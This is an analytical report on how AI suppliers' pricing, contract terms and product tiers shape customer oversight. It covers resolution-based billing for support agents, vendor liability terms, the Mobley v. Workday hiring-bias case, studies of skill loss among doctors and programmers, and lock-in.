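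A business with 20 support staff might pay a supplier $100 a month for each seat. If an AI agent lets the business manage with ten staff, the supplier loses $1,000 a month, so the supplier would benefit from advising the business to have staff check everything the agent writes. A supplier that charges $0.99 for each of 5,000 monthly resolutions earns $4,950, and earns more if the agent resolves more. Outcome-based pricing gives the supplier a strong reason to improve its agent, but also to count doubtful cases as successes. This pricing is better for the business overall if dissatisfied users usually say so.

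Intercom has both incentives because it charges by outcome for Fin, its AI agent, but still charges by the seat for its wider platform. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom executive says the company chose outcome-based pricing for Fin to match the value customers receive. The executive says Intercom was also protecting its own business, since seats "would not be viable" for a product that replaces the work of the people who use them.

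Even a supplier whose interests match those of the business may not serve the user. Sierra's possible outcomes include a "saved cancellation", in which a user who wanted to cancel a subscription decides to stay. If Sierra earns a fee for this, both it and the business gain from making it harder to reach an employee who would cancel it. Landlords who used RealPage had a similar conflict of interest with their tenants.

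### How rivals define a resolution

Fin's rivals define a resolved query in different ways, which makes their prices hard to compare. The main public definitions are in HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, Zendesk's help pages and, for Salesforce's Help Agent, Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. TechTarget gives the prices for Zendesk and HubSpot.

| Supplier | Price per resolution | When silence counts as success | What prevents or cancels the charge |
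|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | After 24 hours | The user asks for more help or returns to the same conversation |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | After 72 hours | The user asks for a person or triggers a handover rule in that time |
| Zendesk | $1.50 to $2 | After 72 hours and an AI check | Staff complete the case, or it fails the check |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 | After two hours, or ten minutes by phone | The user asks for a person or gives negative feedback |
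| Sierra | Negotiated | Depends on the contract | Escalation, in most cases |

HubSpot halved its price in April 2026, when it began charging for each resolution instead of each conversation its agent handled. Like Intercom, it charges even if an employee takes over without being asked. It says that only handovers initiated by the user prevent the charge. Read literally, this means a business could pay even when the agent transfers a conversation because its confidence is low.

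HubSpot is less generous than Intercom about late complaints. If a user emails a business on Monday, receives a help article and replies on Friday that it did not work, Intercom would reverse its charge. HubSpot would keep the first $0.50 because it finalizes the result after 72 hours, and it would charge again if its agent resolved the reopened case.

HubSpot charges for each query its AI agent resolves alone, but charges nothing extra for AI drafts that staff review before sending. It still recommends the drafts to businesses that prefer their staff to remain responsible for all replies, even though it would earn more if they chose the agent.

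Salesforce can charge a business for a conversation that leaves the user unhappy, although it announced that there is no charge if a user "walks away unhappy". Its head of product for the service told Martin that a conversation of more than two turns counts as resolved if the session expires without feedback from the user. A business can therefore pay $2 when a user silently closes the tab and goes to a competitor. The business avoids the charge only if the user says they are unhappy or asks for a person.

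Since September, Salesforce has owned both Fin and the Help Agent, which costs about twice as much. *Salesforce’s new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right* reports that Salesforce sees Fin mainly as a product for smaller businesses, and that some Help Agent customers can pay a monthly fee for each of their members, with unlimited resolutions, instead of paying per resolution. Under those contracts, Salesforce does not lose a fee when a user asks for a person. If Salesforce advised these customers and those who pay per resolution to escalate the same kinds of query at different points, the pricing would be a likely reason.

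### Zendesk's AI check

Zendesk's definition comes closest to measuring whether the agent solved the problem. Since May 2026, the company has sorted automated cases into tiers. After 72 hours of silence, a language model assesses whether the answer in the conversation was satisfactory. Zendesk charges for the case as a verified resolution if it was, and otherwise labels it a "contained" resolution and doesn't charge. Zendesk also doesn't charge for cases that its agent passes to staff, even if the agent has already collected information or verified the user. Its president told CIO Dive that if AI solves 90% of a problem and a person does the rest, "we don't count it".

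A business with 1,000 cases that the AI agent helped with but didn't finish would therefore pay Zendesk nothing, whereas it would pay Intercom $990 if Fin handed those cases over as part of a procedure. But Zendesk has less direct reason than Intercom to improve such handovers, and more reason to encourage the business to automate the last 10%.

The language model that judges the agent's answers can notice when a question about delivery gets an answer about refunds, but it can't tell whether a user followed plausible instructions and found they didn't work. Atlassian also uses a language model as a judge, according to its *About customer service agent resolutions*. Both suppliers run the check themselves, so a business should compare some of the judgements with its own.

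When Zendesk made its billing stricter, it also began counting contained cases in the automated resolution rate it displays, according to its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). If 1,000 conversations include 500 verified resolutions and 150 contained cases, the rate rises from 50% to 65% even though the agent has not improved. Zendesk warned customers about the increase, applied the new definitions to up to two years of past data, and shows verified and contained cases separately. A manager who sees only the headline rate could still conclude that the business needs fewer staff.

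Default settings can also encourage automation. According to an older Zendesk help page on its 2024 pricing, the agent kept answering users after a business had used up its allowance of resolutions, and Zendesk charged for the excess. The business could choose to pause the agent instead, which sent more queries to staff. HubSpot's agent stops taking new conversations when credits run out, although some accounts buy more automatically. Keeping the agent running may be better for users, since a sudden pause could overwhelm staff, but it also earns Zendesk more money.

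### How many resolutions are false?

Independent evidence on this question is mostly analysts' arguments and customers' complaints. Suppliers report the best-known resolution rates, including 76% for Fin and 70% for 4.3 million queries on Salesforce's own help site. Neither figure separates users who confirmed they got help from those who stopped replying.

Durr points out that only the customer knows whether the problem was solved, and the customer has usually left. The supplier instead treats silence as a sign that the query was resolved, a measure it chooses itself and then bills for. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* gives the example of a shopper who decides that returning a piece of furniture isn't worth the trouble. The shopper stops replying, and the furniture shop pays the supplier for a resolved query even though it has lost the shopper's goodwill.

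Confirmed resolutions set a rough lower limit on an agent's success. If a business has 300 confirmed and 400 assumed resolutions for every 1,000 queries, its agent probably solved between 30% and 70% of the queries. The range is wide because many satisfied people never say so. The business could narrow the range by contacting a random sample of the silent users, though many would not reply, or by checking how many silent users phoned about the same problem.

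False resolutions can reverse the choice between suppliers. Durr says that a supplier charging $2 and handling 70% of queries beats one charging $0.50 and handling 30%. If staff cost $6 per query, this is correct by a wide margin:

| Cost of 1,000 queries | AI charges | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 resolutions at $2 | $1,400 | $1,800 | $3,200 |
| 300 resolutions at $0.50 | $150 | $4,200 | $4,350 |

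The more expensive agent saves the business $1,150 compared with the cheaper one. But if 200 of its 700 resolutions are false and each costs the business $10 in lost sales, the business is $850 worse off than with the cheaper agent, assuming all of the cheaper agent's resolutions are real. If staff cost $3 per query, the cheaper agent would cost the business less overall even without any false resolutions.

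Durr advises businesses to get the definition in writing, including how it treats silence, and to test it on four real cases: one the agent handles fully, one it hands over immediately, one it hands over after diagnosis, and one it completes with human approval. Mansfield, who advises companies negotiating with Salesforce, recommends putting the definition, billing reports and a way to resolve disputes in the order form.

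A business should also test how easily users can reach a person, since the right not to pay for escalated cases is worth little if users can't find out how to escalate them. The Help Agent tries to connect a user who asks for a person, but opens a case for later if nobody is free. An employee could pose as a user with a problem the agent can't solve, and record the number of messages and the time needed to reach a person.

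## Workplace assistants and hiring software: sold on time saved, with checking left to the customer

Suppliers of workplace assistants, which draft documents, write code and carry out office tasks, often charge for access or usage, so a wrong answer can earn them as much as a right one. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, customers pay the published rates for what they use, and Anthropic does not guarantee that the output is accurate. A supplier paid for each resolved query, by contrast, usually earns nothing when the user asks to speak to a person.

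Employers buy workplace assistants to save staff time. The more of the assistants' work staff check, the less time they save, and suppliers leave that checking to the customer. Hiring software has the same problem, because a recruiter who reads every application saves little time by having software rank them.

### Advertised savings and the duty to check

Anthropic says users of Claude Code's auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, but this figure doesn't count the hours colleagues spend reviewing those changes. Anthropic's commercial terms make customers responsible for deciding "where human review is appropriate" and require them to warn their own users not to rely on factual claims "without independently checking their accuracy".

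The contrast is sharper at Workday, which sells personnel software. Its website has promised to "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", according to a complaint quoted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). (To disposition candidates is to decide the outcome of their applications, for example by rejecting them.) But in the same lawsuit, which concerns its screening tools, Workday now describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

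OpenAI's business terms have made customers "solely responsible" for evaluating output, with human review "as appropriate", in OpenAI's words. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, add separate duties for particular products:

| Product | What the user has to check |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | "Always verify" the information and exercise independent professional judgment |
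| ChatGPT for Financial Services | Review "important information" before relying on it |
| Dots, OpenAI's personal agents | Provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences" |

The healthcare wording may serve a regulatory purpose as well as a medical one. OpenAI tells clinicians not to rely "primarily or solely on the output" and not to use the product to analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. These instructions are sensible advice for a clinician, but they also closely match two of the four conditions that let clinical software escape regulation as a medical device.

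Asking for more oversight when more is at stake fits the benchmark for overriding. But "appropriate" oversight is hard to plan without knowing where an assistant makes mistakes, and a customer that has just bought one doesn't know whether it makes more of them in contracts or in spreadsheets. A supplier with thousands of customers can find this out much more easily.

### What is left of an hour

Imagine that an employee needs 90 minutes to write a report by hand. With an assistant, the employee has a draft after 30 minutes, which saves an hour. Checking it takes 40 minutes, and correcting the mistakes takes another 10 on average:

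| How the employee produces the report | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 90 minutes | None |
| With the assistant, unchecked | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| With the assistant, checked | 70 minutes | 20 minutes |
| With the assistant, checked and corrected | 80 minutes | 10 minutes |

The supplier could truthfully advertise that its assistant produces a draft in a third of the time, but a customer that checks and corrects every draft saves only 11%. If checking takes 50 minutes instead of 40, that customer saves no time.

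This comparison somewhat understates the time the assistant saves, because people make mistakes too. If a colleague would have spent 15 minutes checking the handwritten report, the assistant saves 25 minutes after corrections, not 10. But checking may become slower if staff lose practice at doing the work themselves.

Some drafts aren't worth 40 minutes of checking. At a staff cost of $60 an hour, each check costs $40. If one draft in ten contains a serious error and the check catches 80% of those errors, staff must check an average of 12.5 drafts to catch one error, at a cost of $500. That is worthwhile for client contracts, where a mistake could cost $5,000, but not for internal memos, where it would cost $50.

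If an employer relies on the advertised saving and gives each employee an hour's extra work for every report, they have to skip the check or find the 40 minutes for it somewhere else. When an error gets through, the supplier can cite its terms and the employer can blame the employee who was supposed to check.

### Copyright cover and edited output

Anthropic and OpenAI do accept responsibility for one kind of error. Each promises its business customers an indemnity, a commitment to cover certain legal claims brought against them by people, such as novelists or photographers, who say the AI's output infringes their intellectual property.

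Anthropic's indemnity is far more generous than its terms for ordinary mistakes. A customer that pays $20,000 a year might publish a brochure containing a copied paragraph and a wrong price. If the paragraph's author sues and wins $300,000, Anthropic pays the full amount, unless an exclusion applies. If the wrong price costs the customer a $300,000 contract, the customer can't recover that loss from Anthropic, because the terms exclude lost business. They also cap most other damages at the previous 12 months' fees.

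This division has some logic. Anthropic chose the training data, and its customers can rarely recognise a copied paragraph, though they are better placed to notice a wrong price. The principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply would support the same split, except for factual errors that a customer is unlikely to spot.

The exclusions give customers reasons to avoid some kinds of intervention:

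| What the customer does | OpenAI's indemnity | Anthropic's indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| Disables or ignores a relevant filter or citation feature | Does not apply | No specific exclusion |
| Modifies the output | Does not apply | Does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from the change |
| Combines the output with another company's product | Does not apply | Does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from the combination |
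| Uses output that it should know is infringing | Does not apply | Does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from that use |

OpenAI's filter condition is fairly easy to defend, because a customer who switches off a filter that blocks copied text makes a claim more likely. But the condition also discourages a software team from switching off a filter that keeps blocking harmless code, even if the team has good evidence that the filter is wrong.

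The condition on modified output is harder to reconcile with advice to check the output. Suppose the customer corrects the wrong price in the brochure and publishes the rest unchanged, and the copied paragraph's author then sues. Under Anthropic's wording, the correction shouldn't matter, because the claim does not arise from the correction. OpenAI's wording, read literally, removes the cover because the customer modified the output. A court might read the clause more narrowly, but a cautious customer would not want to depend on that.

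Such a customer has a reason to ask the assistant for a new draft instead of correcting the old one. Marriott similarly preferred hotels to adjust the inputs to its pricing system rather than change the recommended prices. But a new draft can introduce new errors, and a customer billed by usage also has to pay for that draft.

The condition on combining products matters most for code, because programmers usually add generated code to software that other people wrote. OpenAI also warns that output from its coding agent, Codex, may be subject to third-party licences, so programmers have good reason to check where the code might have come from. A programmer who finds a problem and uses the code anyway could lose the cover, but deliberately not checking is also risky because of both companies' "should have known" conditions.

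### Approving an agent's actions

When an assistant only drafts text, the user can check it before using it. An agent can send an email or buy a ticket itself, so the user has to decide whether to approve each action in advance.

Anthropic has largely moved away from approvals in Claude Code, where users were accepting almost every permission prompt. Its terms for individual users are more demanding. Anthropic says they cover actions as well as text, and users agree not to rely on either "without independently confirming their accuracy", as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

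If users had to confirm every action before it took effect, auto mode would save them very little time. The two kinds of advice are compatible if users can check afterwards, for example by reviewing finished code before they release it. But checking afterwards is too late if the agent has already sent an email or deleted a database.

OpenAI doesn't require users to approve each action a Dot takes. It expects them to set clear instructions and appropriate limits and to review "actions and communications", but doesn't specify whether they should do so before or after the Dot acts. For purchases, users must give appropriate guidance, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. They are responsible for all transactions made on their behalf.

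A spending limit can be better oversight than approving every purchase. If an agent makes 40 small purchases a month and each approval takes 30 seconds, the user spends 20 minutes approving them. If one purchase a month is wrong and costs the user $15 after refunds, approval is worthwhile only for someone who values their time at less than $45 an hour. For a $2,000 flight, the 30-second approval is worthwhile. OpenAI's terms allow both choices, but the user pays if the limit is too high.

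Liability law, as well as suppliers' contracts, can give customers a duty to supervise AI. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply US law on human agents to AI. They argue that customers could be liable for negligent supervision if they fail to take reasonable care and their AI agent harms somebody else. Customers could also be liable for carelessly choosing an unsuitable agent.

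Gabison and Xian also give reasons to hold suppliers liable. Users may be badly placed to detect a defect, and those who do may be unable to change how the agent works. Suppliers object that they can't predict how every customer will use their products, so they can't quantify the risk. Economic theory suggests letting the two sides divide the risk by contract, but few small customers can negotiate with a large AI company. Gabison and Xian say that legislators and courts first need to clarify who is liable when there is no contract.

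### Why the cheaper version may do less

Suppliers can also sell different versions of an agent, each with its own limits on what the agent may do. In Caro-Burnett's model, limiting the cheaper versions can protect sales of the expensive ones even if liability is not a concern.

Each product in the model has a price, a limit on autonomy, and an interface that includes oversight tools such as activity logs, permission settings and approval controls. Customers differ in their readiness to delegate, meaning how much they would gain from giving the work to an error-free AI. Neither the supplier nor the customer can fully observe how reliable the AI will be on a particular task.

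A customer who delegates a share q of the task can expect a payoff of

1 − q + q × (x − L)

Suppose doing the whole task personally is worth 1 and delegating it to an AI that makes no errors is worth 2. If the expected loss from errors is 1.25, delegating is worth only 0.75, so the customer should do the task personally. An interface that is twice as rich, for example one with a structured form that makes the instructions clearer, halves the expected loss to 0.625. Delegating is then worth 1.375, which is more than doing the task personally.

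With the poorer interface, the AI would still offer to do the task. Caro-Burnett assumes that it offers whenever x is greater than L, regardless of what the customer could achieve alone. A supplier could correct this by changing how it evaluates the AI. For instance, it could give a hospital's claims-review AI credit for referring a claim that a human reviewer would handle better.

The supplier's pricing problem is easier to see in a simplified example. A supplier has 100 occasional users and 100 heavy users, who would pay these amounts each month:

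| | Limited autonomy | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional user | $16 | $20 |
| Heavy user | $30 | $60 |

The supplier can sell the limited version for $16 and the full version for $46. Heavy users gain $14 from either, so we assume they choose the full one. Monthly revenue is $6,200. If the supplier removes the limit from the cheap version, it can charge occasional users $20, but heavy users will no longer pay $46 for the same thing, and revenue falls to $4,000. The limit therefore earns the supplier $2,200 a month, even if full autonomy costs nothing to provide and creates no liability.

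Caro-Burnett shows that, under certain assumptions about how readiness and reliability vary, a supplier earns the most when its products for customers with higher readiness have at least as much autonomy and at least as rich an interface as its products for less ready customers. People who delegate more work also gain more from having it done accurately. A customer who buys the basic product may therefore get a less autonomous AI and fewer tools for overseeing it.

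Caro-Burnett compared this prediction with 35 AI products and deployments documented on 7 and 8 May 2026. Each product or deployment got an autonomy score and an interface score, each based on eight components. The two scores had a correlation of 0.55 across all 35 and 0.90 among the 14 general-purpose commercial ones.

These figures are a weak test of the model. Caro-Burnett coded the examples with help from ChatGPT and chose them to illustrate different designs, so they are not a representative sample. The scores also compare products from different suppliers, while the model is about one supplier's products. A cautious supplier would probably add logs and approval controls to its most autonomous products even if it had no interest in protecting their price. To separate caution from price protection, researchers could look for suppliers that restrict a cheap version even though the same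 AI performs the same tasks safely in the expensive one.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a supplier can avoid liability by leaving the final decision to its customer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

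Workday argued that the federal laws on discrimination by employers did not cover it because it was a software vendor. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to its software. At that stage she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

Lin contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out every applicant over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its software takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did take part, by rejecting some applicants and recommending others.

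She also considered a supplier that knowingly sold a tool that rejected graduates of historically Black colleges, to employers who did not know it did this. Without liability for agents, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. However, she dismissed the claim that Workday itself had discriminated intentionally, for lack of specific facts. She also dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it found candidates for employers. The main remaining claims concern disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intends it to.

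A recruiter's power to overrule the software may matter little if the recruiter never sees most of the applications. One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, rates how well an applicant's skills match the job as strong, good, fair or low. If 400 people apply and a recruiter spends three minutes on each, reading every application takes 20 hours. Reading only 50 rated "strong" takes two and a half hours. The recruiter saves 17.5 hours by not considering the other 350 people, although the software has not formally rejected any of them.

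In May 2025, Lin allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a nationwide opt-in collective. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs had met the low bar for this early stage. The collective covers people whose applications went through Workday's AI because the employer turned those features on. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that it does not cover people screened only on criteria the employer chose.

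This distinction gives Workday a reason to encourage employers to choose their own criteria. Workday may be responsible if the AI gives a qualified driver a low score, but an employer that tells the software to reject drivers without a licence has made that decision itself. More control would help employers that know which criteria predict good performance, but for others it could mainly shift the blame from Workday to them.

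### The 2026 rulings and the missing evidence

Lin expanded the case in June 2026 by allowing claims under California law, even for applicants outside the state, and a claim that the software used employment gaps as a proxy for disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

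Workday did better in disputes over evidence. It says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. But in May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that it could withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). That is a legitimate use of legal privilege, but it means employers cannot rely on the results to defend their own hiring.

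The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. The data belong to the employers, and Workday's contracts prohibit it from freely accessing them. Strydom therefore advises employers to record which features they turned on, which criteria they set and why.

The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger groups of applicants in a class action. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so the court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. It also says there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people.

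According to Workday, the plaintiffs' declarations mention 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and applicants report rejection or silence from both groups. This supports Workday's point that many rejections had nothing to do with those features, but it is poor evidence that the features are harmless, because most applicants are unsuccessful anyway. If a feature cut older applicants' chance of an interview from 10% to 5%, the share without an interview would rise only from 90% to 95%, a change that would be very hard to notice in individual accounts.

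Comparing rejection rates by age could detect such a difference if the comparison accounted for qualifications and job type. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not attempt an analysis by age because the data obtained for the case do not include applicants' ages. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. It will hear arguments on the class action and the age collective on 9 March 2027.

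## Skill loss and the cost of leaving a supplier

Recruiters who have let software rank applicants for years may struggle to go back to reading all 400 applications themselves. Staff who intervene less get less practice, so they may perform worse without the software. That would make it more expensive for the customer to stop using it or change supplier, and the supplier could then charge more or take less trouble over complaints. Advice to rely on the software may therefore help the supplier keep the customer, whether or not the supplier intended that.

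Researchers have studied the effects on practice and skill, mostly among doctors and programmers. The claims about switching costs and bargaining power rest mainly on economic reasoning.

### What staff stop practising

People who intervene less almost inevitably get less practice at something, but that may not matter. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software engineers, found that they break problems down less, use the debugger less and read documentation less often when they work with AI. They get more practice at designing software and directing AI agents.

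A customer becomes dependent on a supplier only if its staff lose skills it would need without that supplier. An engineer who has stopped reading documentation can ask a rival's AI instead, but one who can no longer find faults in code will have trouble judging any supplier's output.

### The colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known evidence of skill loss. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

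The researchers compared two sets of examinations done without AI, one from roughly the three months before the system arrived and the other from roughly the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

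The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

However, the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations almost doubled. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises the published objections, also notes that the number of advanced growths found per examination did not significantly decline.

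The last column of the table is another reason for caution. Randomised trials have found that this kind of AI raises detection by about 8 points, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas less often with AI than before it arrived. Their own detection skills might have declined by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients might have had fewer adenomas. The difference between the doctors' detection rates before AI and with it was also small enough to be due to chance.

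About two-thirds of the overall drop came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Groups that start with unusually high rates often fall back towards the average anyway, and the researchers mention this possibility for the centres with the highest rates.

Even if AI caused the fall, lost practice is a doubtful explanation. The doctors had 28 years' experience on average, and they still did almost half their later examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. Doctors could probably recover from that faster than from a loss of skill.

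### Replies and a newer trial

In a published letter of the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may use their attention better, for example by checking that they have seen the whole bowel. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. These are easy precautions, but the Polish doctors often worked days without AI and their results still fell. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

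Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a growth at least 5 mm across. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's rate afterwards differed significantly from its starting rate.

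Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI was removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any decline may be temporary. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths, which doctors might be the first to miss. The Norwegian result is too imprecise to rule out a fall among experienced doctors from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish decline.

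If clinicians' skills declined only temporarily, a hospital that dropped its supplier would have a few months of worse detection. That would be serious for patients, but it would give the supplier much less power over the hospital than a permanent loss of skill would. There is also little evidence that clinicians lose skill at all. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence only in the Polish study.

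### Programmers who learn with AI

Controlled experiments with programmers give stronger evidence, but they mostly test whether people fail to learn something new rather than whether experts forget what they know.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 developers complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half. On a later quiz taken without AI, the assisted group scored about 4 points lower out of 27. They also had not saved a significant amount of time on the tasks. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a programmer most needs for judging when to override an AI.

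Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four developers who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the second group may already have been keener to learn.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The agent's users built better web games but understood their own code much less. When everyone had to extend their game without the agent, its users had little advantage overall, and they did worse than chatbot users whose first version had been equally good. Students who automatically accepted the agent's edits tended to understand the least. A company whose staff were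 in that position would have working software that they could not easily maintain without the agent.

Skill loss can show up within days. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI scored 89% on a coding task, and those without it scored 69%. Two days later, the AI group scored 39% on a quiz about the material, compared with 52% for the others.

AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates the same maximum time to study a topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those allowed to use AI scored 7 points higher on a test taken without it, and about 4 points higher a week later. The gains faded among students who had AI write for them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar split among 10,419 competitive programmers. Signs of relying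 on AI during practice were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those linked to elite competition teams.

Fan (2026) reviews this research in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* and concludes that it cannot show whether AI is eroding skills across the population. Fan also describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. An ordinary AI tutor lowered later exam scores by 17%, but a version that gave hints instead of answers caused no detectable harm. Suppliers' product design, as well as their advice, can therefore affect how much skill users keep.

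An employer can lose a skill through staff turnover if new staff never learn it, even when no one forgets it. Suppose two of a hotel group's ten revenue managers leave each year, and their replacements only work with the pricing system. After three years, up to six of the ten may never have set prices without it.

### Stopping and switching

Weaker skills make it harder to stop using AI, but not necessarily to change supplier. Suppose a hotel pays $20,000 a year for pricing software, and pricing by hand would cost it $30,000 in staff time and lost revenue. Once its managers are out of practice, pricing by hand would cost $45,000. A supplier with no competitors could now charge up to $45,000 instead of $30,000. But if a rival sells equally good software for $20,000 and moving to it costs $4,000, the current supplier cannot charge much more than $24,000 in the first year, no matter how much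 skill the managers have lost.

Lost skill can still weaken the hotel's bargaining position with its supplier. Managers who can no longer tell a good price from a bad one will find it hard to compare two systems, and they may have to set prices themselves while the hotel switches. None of the studies of doctors and programmers measured these difficulties or what suppliers charged afterwards.

### Lock-in through customisation

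Custom settings can also make it costly to leave a supplier. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists retraining and evaluating models, rebuilding workflows and retraining staff among the costs of moving to a new AI provider. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that customers who have adapted their data, workflows and staff skills to one supplier may face substantial costs if they leave. Both claims are plausible, but neither paper estimates the costs.

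Some customisation can't be transferred to another supplier. An alert threshold chosen for Epic's sepsis model, for example, might flag every patient or none on a rival's scale, so a hospital would have to test the new model on its own patients and choose a new threshold. Staff training can be just as specific to one supplier, as with the certification that RealPage required of landlords' own revenue managers.

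Written rules are easier to move, but rebuilding them takes time. If a hotel group has 400 pricing rules and each takes 15 minutes to re-enter and test, the move takes 100 hours. At $60 an hour, that costs $6,000, more than the group would save in the first year by switching to a rival that is $5,000 cheaper. The group could reduce the cost by dropping rules that no longer help, if it could identify them.

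A supplier may gain from encouraging customers to customise a system, even when the advice is good. For example, if managers raise prices for every wedding, a rule that does this automatically saves them the trouble of checking.

### Who owns the override log?

A log of past overrides could be the most valuable thing a customer can take to a rival supplier. If it includes the reasons and results, it shows what the staff knew that the system did not. An entry recording that a manager raised a room's price from $150 to $180 because of a wedding, and that the room sold, would be useful with any pricing system, whereas one recording only that the manager rejected recommendation 4,817 would be useless outside the original system.

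A clause giving the customer ownership of its data may not settle who owns this log. Workday's customers own their applicants' data, for example, but a hiring log would combine those data with the software's ratings and the recruiters' decisions. A supplier could argue that it owns the ratings.

A customer that wants to keep its options open should have the contract state:

- that it owns the whole log, including the recommendations, final decisions, reasons and results
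- that it can export the log in a format other software can read, both during the contract and for some time after it ends
- whether the supplier may use the log to improve the product for other customers, including competitors

The last point matters because a hotel's best overrides may contain local knowledge that gives it an advantage. If the supplier trains a shared system on those overrides, nearby competitors could benefit too.

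### A model of lock-in

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models how lock-in affects a supplier's incentive to prevent harm. The supplier first chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on making it safer. The customer sees both choices, decides whether to adopt the system, and then chooses how closely to monitor it. If harm occurs, closer monitoring and easier auditing make it more likely that someone has the evidence to hold the supplier responsible.

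The model assumes that switching costs weaken the customer's recourse, meaning its ability to recover its losses. When there is evidence, the customer recovers this share of the harm:

d / (1 + s)

Here d is the share of its loss that a customer would recover if leaving were free, and s is the switching cost. If d is 1, a customer recovers half its loss when s is 1 and a tenth when s is 9. A customer that can't credibly threaten to leave has less use for evidence, so it spends less on monitoring.

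Burnat and Davidson also assume that customers adopt any system that meets a fixed minimum standard of auditability. They derive from these assumptions that the supplier will only just meet that standard, because more auditability costs money and exposes the supplier to more penalties. Higher switching costs then reduce monitoring, which lowers the supplier's risk of penalties and its spending on safety, so the product becomes more dangerous even though the supplier's paperwork looks the same.

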